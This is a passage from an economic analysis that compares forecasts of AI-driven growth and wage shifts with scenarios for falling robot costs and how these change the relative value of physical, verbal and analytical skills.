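| General public | 28.5 |
| AI experts | 85.7 |

The forecasts for 2030 are much lower, between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent of extra growth. If they are right, software AI will have changed the economy only slightly by then, even though its abilities are advancing fast. Firms need time to reorganise work around a new tool.

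Althoff and Reichardt note that the economists' 23.4 points are close to their own projected wage gain of 28 per cent, but the two figures have different baselines. Growing at 2.9 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent for 25 years adds 23.4 per cent of today's economy, but makes the economy of 2050 only about 13 per cent larger than it would have been otherwise. The model's 28 per cent is relative to an economy without AI, so the comparable figure is 13 per cent, and the model's projected gain is roughly twice as large.

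In the 2025 version, Althoff and Reichardt compared their projections with American survey data and found that 5 to 10 per cent of the predicted shift in total pay between occupations had happened by late 2025. This came from changes in employment, as wages had not measurably responded. Some of the employment shift began before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused all of it.

Anthropic estimated that robots would become the cheaper option for a tenth of work after 40 years if their prices fell 3 per cent a year, which would be 2066 counting from 2026. The table combines this rate of decline and the faster ones with two invented dates for software AI's effect on office pay.

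| Yearly fall in robots' total cost | Robots cheaper for 10% of work | Gap if software changes office pay by 2030 | Gap if it does so by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2066 | 36 years | 26 years |
| 5% | 2050 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 2038 | 8 years | Robots come 2 years earlier |
| 20% | 2031 | 1 year | Robots come 9 years earlier |

The stages can therefore overlap or even happen in reverse order. If offices are slow to reorganise and robots get cheaper quickly, physical skill could lose relative value without first gaining much.

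The two dates are also linked, because software AI can speed up robotics research and take over much of the engineering work that adds to the cost of an installed robot. Rapid progress in software would therefore bring the robot stage closer, so very capable software and very expensive robots would be unlikely to coexist for decades.

In one scenario, the cost of robots falls by 3 per cent a year until AI can do most robotics engineering, and by 15 per cent a year after that. Robots then become cheaper than human workers for a tenth of work around 2037 if AI reaches that point in 2030, or around 2041 if it does so in 2035. The present rate of decline hardly matters, since a rate of 5 per cent until 2030 would bring the 2037 date forward by only about half a year. Forecasts that extrapolate past robot prices are therefore most useful to people who doubt that AI will ever do much of the engineering.

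Even then, there would be delays while developers test robots in real homes and workplaces, customers come to trust them near children and gas pipes, and factories build them. A tenth of American work is roughly the work of 16 million people. If each robot worked long hours and replaced two people, the country would need 8 million robots to do that work. Building them would take 16 years at 500,000 a year, or between four and five years if production started at that level and doubled every year.

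### What depends on robots staying expensive

Freund and Mann's projection of a higher return to manual skill depends entirely on their scenario, in which AI automates only what language models can do. They note that the same framework could cover self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. A robot that did repairs would then affect repairers the same way record-processing software affects clerks.

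In the 2026 version of Althoff and Reichardt's model, the growth of physical occupations depends on AI being only software. Under that assumption, total pay rises most in building maintenance and construction. Cheap robots would reverse this growth first in jobs that require little besides manual skill, and probably later in trades that also require diagnosis.

The projected fall in extra pay for verbal and analytical skill comes from software and would happen without robots, so cheap robots would not simply restore the old relative values. If software had already halved the extra pay for analytical skill, robots would have to cut the extra pay for craft by more than half before physical skill was worth less relative to analytical skill than it is today. Where physical skill already earns almost no extra pay, as in generic lifting and carrying, robots would mainly affect the number of jobs.
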